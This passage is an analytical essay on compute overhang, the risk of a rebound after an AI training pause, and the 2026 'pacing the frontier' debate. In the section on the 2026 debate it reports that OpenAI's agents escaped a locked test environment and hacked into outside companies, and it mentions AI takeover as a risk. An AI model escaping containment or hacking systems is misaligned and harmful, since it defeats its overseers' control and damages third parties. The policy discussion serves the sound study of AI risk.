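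The winner of a race shows everyone else that the goal can be reached, which weakens the case for racing. Norbert Wiener, whom Gwern quoted on the atomic bomb, thought that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already about halfway to finding it. He expected that, after the first bomb, scientists anywhere could repeat the work within a few years. Several developers matched GPT-3 within about two years. A first mover therefore gains only what it can secure before others catch up, and its rivals start scaling sooner than they otherwise would have.

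For a state, a large surplus of computing power can be a reason for patience. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States has room to slow down because its real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI computing power, rather than a few months' lead in research. A country with that much in reserve could presumably speed up again if it had to. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while American companies keep theirs separate. If five American developers each had a fifth of the country's total, each would have only 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project. Most of the advantage would then depend on whether the government could bring the companies together.

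### Whether publishing the argument was dangerous

In a comment on Jones's post, Gwern attributed OpenAI's lead to a belief in scaling that its competitors lacked. One reader was not sure the comment should get much attention, because OpenAI seemed more altruistic than most AI research groups and the comment was "essentially a persuasive essay" for why others should compete with OpenAI.

Jones replied that technology executives could easily ask for themselves why a competitor had something they lacked. He said he would be very surprised if the leaders of Google Brain and DeepMind were not already arguing about it. He was more puzzled that OpenAI had started selling access to GPT-3, which gave everybody compelling evidence. He guessed that OpenAI wanted to show investors how it would make money, so that it could raise the $10 billion it might need to keep up with Google. Someone answered that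 it takes a lot to change a large company's direction, so executives might have the thought and still do nothing.

A forum moderator also worried that the post itself might encourage companies to scale up without concern for safety, but decided to promote it to a wider audience. The moderator thought the view was already fairly common in machine learning, so keeping quiet would change little, while a clear account might help people coordinate. Promotion also mainly reached readers who cared about safety, and the post had already spread on Hacker News.

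The moderator was probably right that the post did little harm, but the first of those reasons looks weak. Jones later said that few people had reacted to GPT-3 as strongly as he had, so an essay could in principle have spread the view. But a product, ChatGPT, convinced most companies, so Jones had reason to pay more attention to what OpenAI was selling than to forum posts.

### Scaling early to keep the gap small

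Jones began his post with a remark by another forum user, orthonormal, who had written in July 2020 that GPT-3 "at least reduces the chance of a hardware overhang". If developers always train models about as large as they can, no surplus of hardware builds up for somebody to use later. Jones thought nearly the opposite, that GPT-3 had revealed an existing surplus and would set off a rush to use it.

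Altman gave the best-known version of orthonormal's argument in February 2023, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was for AGI to come soon and for takeoff from there to be slow. An early arrival seemed to make coordination easier, and to make a slow takeoff more likely "due to less of a compute overhang". A slow takeoff would give people more time to work out by experiment how to make AI safe.

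Readers disagreed about which overhang he meant. Some thought he meant the older kind, in which chips might improve so much during a ten-year halt in AGI research that a small cluster, or even a laptop, could run the eventual AGI. The discussion of *Taboo "compute overhang"* raised another possibility, that an AGI built early, with less compute, would have less room to improve quickly by redesigning itself.

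The date of AGI matters less to this argument than what developers do in the meantime. Suppose AGI arrives in 2033, either after ten years of steady work or after a sudden effort at the end of ten idle years. Only the second case creates a large overhang. The argument is strongest against neglect. If everyone had ignored language models for five more years, the first serious attempt might have produced something very powerful, with little public discussion and hardly any safety research.

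### A two-year pause in numbers

People mostly use Altman's argument against proposals to pause or cap AI training. The size of the jump after a restriction ends depends on what companies do with their money while it lasts, as a small model can illustrate.

Suppose that the largest training run normally grows fourfold a year. Chips do 1.4 times as much work per dollar each year, and rising spending supplies the remaining factor of 4 ÷ 1.4, or about 2.9. A government freezes the size of the largest run for two years and then lifts the freeze overnight. If the spending available for a run has meanwhile grown by a factor of s each year, the next run can be larger by

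(1.4 × s)^2.

| Yearly growth in spending during the pause | Jump at the end | Normal growth released at once | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 times | 6 months | 18 months |
| 1.5-fold | 4.4 times | 13 months | 11 months |
| 2-fold | 7.8 times | 18 months | 6 months |
| 2.9-fold, as before | 16 times | 24 months | None |

In the first row, developers only replace old chips with better ones for the same money. In the last row, they keep buying chips as before and immediately catch up with the fourfold trend.

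The last two columns always add up to 24 months, because any growth that a pause does not release at the end remains as delay. Even in the worst row, developers get no further than they would have been on that date without a pause. Critics of a pause therefore have to show that the lost time with intermediate models matters more than the delay. This is hard to show in the first row, where the pause gains a year and a half and ends in a twofold jump. They have a good case in the last row, where people get two years with weaker models and then no time with the intermediate ones.

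The model does not account for improvements in methods. Under a cap on compute alone, developers can immediately use most new methods in models below the cap, except those that help only in very large runs, so most of that progress happens during the pause. A ban on all AI progress would leave more improvements to be made when it ended, but companies would also have less reason to look for them.

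### RobertM's objection and a jump of 32,000

In *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, RobertM (2024) argued that critics of a pause must believe that most useful safety research will come from studying models close to superhuman. They must also believe that a pause would leave researchers with less of this research done by the time AI reaches a given level, because AI progress would rebound so fast afterward. RobertM granted the first belief for the sake of argument but disputed the second. RobertM reasoned that a pause directly gives people more time, while the rebound is only a side effect, so the burden of proof should be on those who think the side effect is larger.

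RobertM expected a pause to reduce demand for everything AI progress needs, including chips, research on algorithms, software for large training runs, and people. Companies would build fewer factories, and fewer students would enter the field. Much of the remaining work would also have to be done in sequence, so companies could not quickly use up any surplus that had built up. If the final approach to superhuman AI would take a couple of years anyway, an overhang takes much time away from researchers only if companies can use it up within months, or perhaps a year.

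A reader answered with a calculation for a three-year pause. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card was four times as good as the 3090 at running models, so three further generations would give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as much compute for the same money. Better algorithms would multiply that by at least another 64, giving 4,096. If companies' maximum spending on one run doubled each year, the total would grow eightfold, to about 32,000.

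This is much too high. Nvidia took about two years to get from the 3090 to the 4090, so three years would bring one and a half generations, or a factor of eight. The reader also expected a pause to cap only the largest runs while other research continued, in which case most of the gain from algorithms would already have appeared. That leaves 8 × 8 = 64, about the estimated step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If chips improve 1.4-fold a year, the total is about 22. Either jump would still be larger than any between successive record holders since GPT-3.

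The two also disagreed about demand. RobertM took the chip shortage of 2023 as a sign that manufacturers were cautious even in a boom, and would be more cautious if their largest customers stopped training. The reader pointed out that Nvidia also sold chips for video games, and argued that companies would want more and more chips to run existing models.

Later events support the reader's view. By 2026, the final training run of a typical Claude model was only a small part of Anthropic's computing bill. A cap on only the largest runs would therefore probably leave most chip purchases in place, which puts the world closer to the lower rows of the table than RobertM expected. A broader ban that also hurt sales would move it back toward the upper rows.

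Developers who stopped building could not catch up immediately, because new capacity takes years to add. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a significant upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. Crusoe planned to expand its data centre in Abilene, Texas, to 1.2 gigawatts in two years, while Meta's larger Hyperion cluster may take four or five.

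### How a pause ends

In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Stein-Perlman argued that a restriction on training leads to rapid progress later only if the restriction ends suddenly or developers find a way around it, and they can then return to something like the old trend.

The rule could end suddenly if it expired, a court struck it down, or a government panicked about a foreign rival. Stein-Perlman therefore recommended a ceiling that rises gradually, or safety audits of large runs, over a fixed ceiling that disappears after a few years. Some advocates of a pause reject the premise. One reader of Nora Belrose's 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire* called it a straw man to treat a pause as a temporary measure by some countries, because its supporters wanted it to last until stronger international regulation was possible.

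Stein-Perlman expected developers to catch up partly after a pause, doing better than resuming growth at the old rate but not returning fully to the trend. GPT-4 would have been worse if somebody had tried a run of that size in 2018, because developers learn from each run how to do the next. Strong models also bring in revenue, investors and researchers. Developers would lose much of this experience and support in a pause, so a full return to the trend is unlikely.

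The answer also affects what a company risks by pausing alone. If progress only resumes at the old rate, the company's lead shrinks permanently by the length of the pause, but if the company can catch up, it recovers the lead. So a leading developer cannot easily argue both that a pause would cause a dangerous rebound and that it would permanently lose its lead by pausing alone.

### Looking for a precedent

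In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger describes going through several hundred graphs of cost, output or performance. He was looking for a case in which something external stopped a technology's progress while its main input kept improving, and the technology then caught up quickly. He found no good example.

The closest case was the land speed record. It stopped rising in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and significant progress resumed only in 1963. By then private buyers could get jet engines, which manufacturers had developed for aircraft. The record rose extremely fast for two years, but it did not quite reach the old trend before stalling again. Record attempts were cheap and unimportant and accounted for almost none of the demand for jet engines, whereas AI is one of the main markets for the chips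 it uses.

Progress in optical cables fits the expected curve much better, as it paused and then returned to the trend. But the pause came from a technical difficulty, since the next generation needed three changes at once. OpenAI's pretraining progress, which was slow before 2026 and rapid afterwards, may be a similar case if gw's explanation is right.

Heninger suggested several reasons why bans do not produce overhangs. Governments rarely lift them completely. In 1974 American scientists stopped all experiments with recombinant DNA, and a year later they replaced the ban with strict guidelines. Investors and students also lose interest in a banned technology. People have modest expectations of lifting restrictions on other technologies, such as nuclear power. Advocates think that lighter regulation could make new reactors ten times cheaper, as they were in the 1960s. Nobody expects them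 to become a million times cheaper, as they would if the cost trend of that decade were extended to the present.

A reader replied on the AI Impacts blog that AI might be different because its bottleneck could be compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. That is a fair point. Heninger's search is also limited because, although he looked at a great many graphs, very few of them can have included an external ban that was later lifted in full. The lack of a precedent therefore mostly shows that full reversals are rare, and is weaker evidence of what would follow one.

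The World Wide Web, which nobody had banned beforehand, is a better precedent for hardware that sits ready before its main use arrives. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) recalls that the web went quickly from an obscure standard to a household name because homes and offices already had computers, and many had modems.

### More chips and less overhang

Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* contends that Altman's argument is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's efforts to obtain more chips. If a surplus of compute makes takeoff faster, a company that wants a slow takeoff should not try to increase the world's supply. In a later comment on the essay, the author wrote that it had aged well because OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025.

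One defence is that chips in constant use are not a surplus. If demand for chips grows as fast as supply, developers move up through each size of model in turn, and no surplus accumulates. Training runs roughly followed this pattern after GPT-3, when each record run was at most eight times the size of the last. But early scaling does not seem to have used up the slack, because successful models attracted money for more chips. The spending overhang was perhaps 10 in 2020 and 2021 and about 13 at the end of 2025. Both numbers are rough, but Altman's argument suggests the overhang should have clearly fallen after five years of very fast growth.

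The defence is even weaker for the older kind of overhang, because chips that now serve customers can later run copies of a more powerful model. A reader of Stein-Perlman's essay estimated that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train and needs about eight to run. Every new data centre therefore adds to the number of copies that could start running soon after somebody trains a much more capable system.

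### Holding back

If doubt is the main thing stopping developers from scaling, a convincing success is dangerous because it removes that doubt. On this view, a developer that wants slow progress should avoid spectacular demonstrations and think hard before selling its best models. The spending that followed ChatGPT is good evidence that a success can have this effect.

But people who underestimate AI for longer because of secrecy will change their minds more abruptly, and they will have had less practice in dealing with weaker systems. Stein-Perlman noted that a developer could get some of the benefits of a general release by instead sharing a model with safety researchers or showing officials what it can do. If only one developer holds back, others can still use the surplus.

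Restricting the supply of chips avoids much of this difficulty. Stein-Perlman pointed out that raising the cost of compute does not create an overhang in the way that a cap on training can. One of RobertM's readers preferred to delay chip factories because nobody can quickly make up for a large plant that opens five years late. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* adds that governments have considerable leverage because AI depends on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain. But such limits would also affect ordinary uses of AI and would do nothing about the chips that companies already have.

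### The pacing debate of 2026

By July 2026, Altman had changed his emphasis. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, and OpenAI had paused its own model training. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman then said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", so that society had time to prepare for new capabilities. In 2023 he had wanted gradual progress and thought an early start would help achieve it, but he now thought it might require developers to slow down.

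On July 28 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported the next day that it had over 1,200 signatures, and Willison (2026) put the count at 1,324 a few days later. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". As Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

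The signatories were worried about competition and about AI that speeds up AI research. Their request does not depend on an overhang, but a large stock of chips makes the danger worse, because automated researchers could use the chips at once. Daniel Eth, quoted by Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compared a pause to braking a car, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take it from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour. This is similar to Bostrom's original concern about the time after human-level AI.

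Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a pause infeasible and undesirable but wanted development to slow down. He argued against a pause because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He did not cite the risk of a rebound after a pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wanted to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, he wanted development to resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. A slow restart would prevent most of the rebound, but a government that had just failed to reach a deal might not have the patience for it.

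Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, comes closest to stating the old argument. He thinks that halting AI and resuming later in a worse position would be a blunder, and prefers pacing because it flattens the curve. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, uses "overhang" in almost the opposite way. He suggests that slower development would help the leading companies by giving them time to reduce the overhangs that advances in their models create.

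A proposal by Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, makes it possible to estimate the jump. They would have companies move chips from research on stronger models to customers and safety work. In their example, a company cuts the share of its compute that goes to such research from 64% to 19%. If the rule ended overnight, it could move the chips back and have

64 ÷ 19 ≈ 3.4 times

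as much compute for that research. The factor would be the same after one year or five, because a limit set as a percentage lets research grow along with the company's stock of chips. Under the fixed ceiling in the two-year model, the jump gets larger every year that the ceiling stays in place. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They think this is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to put a more durable policy in place.
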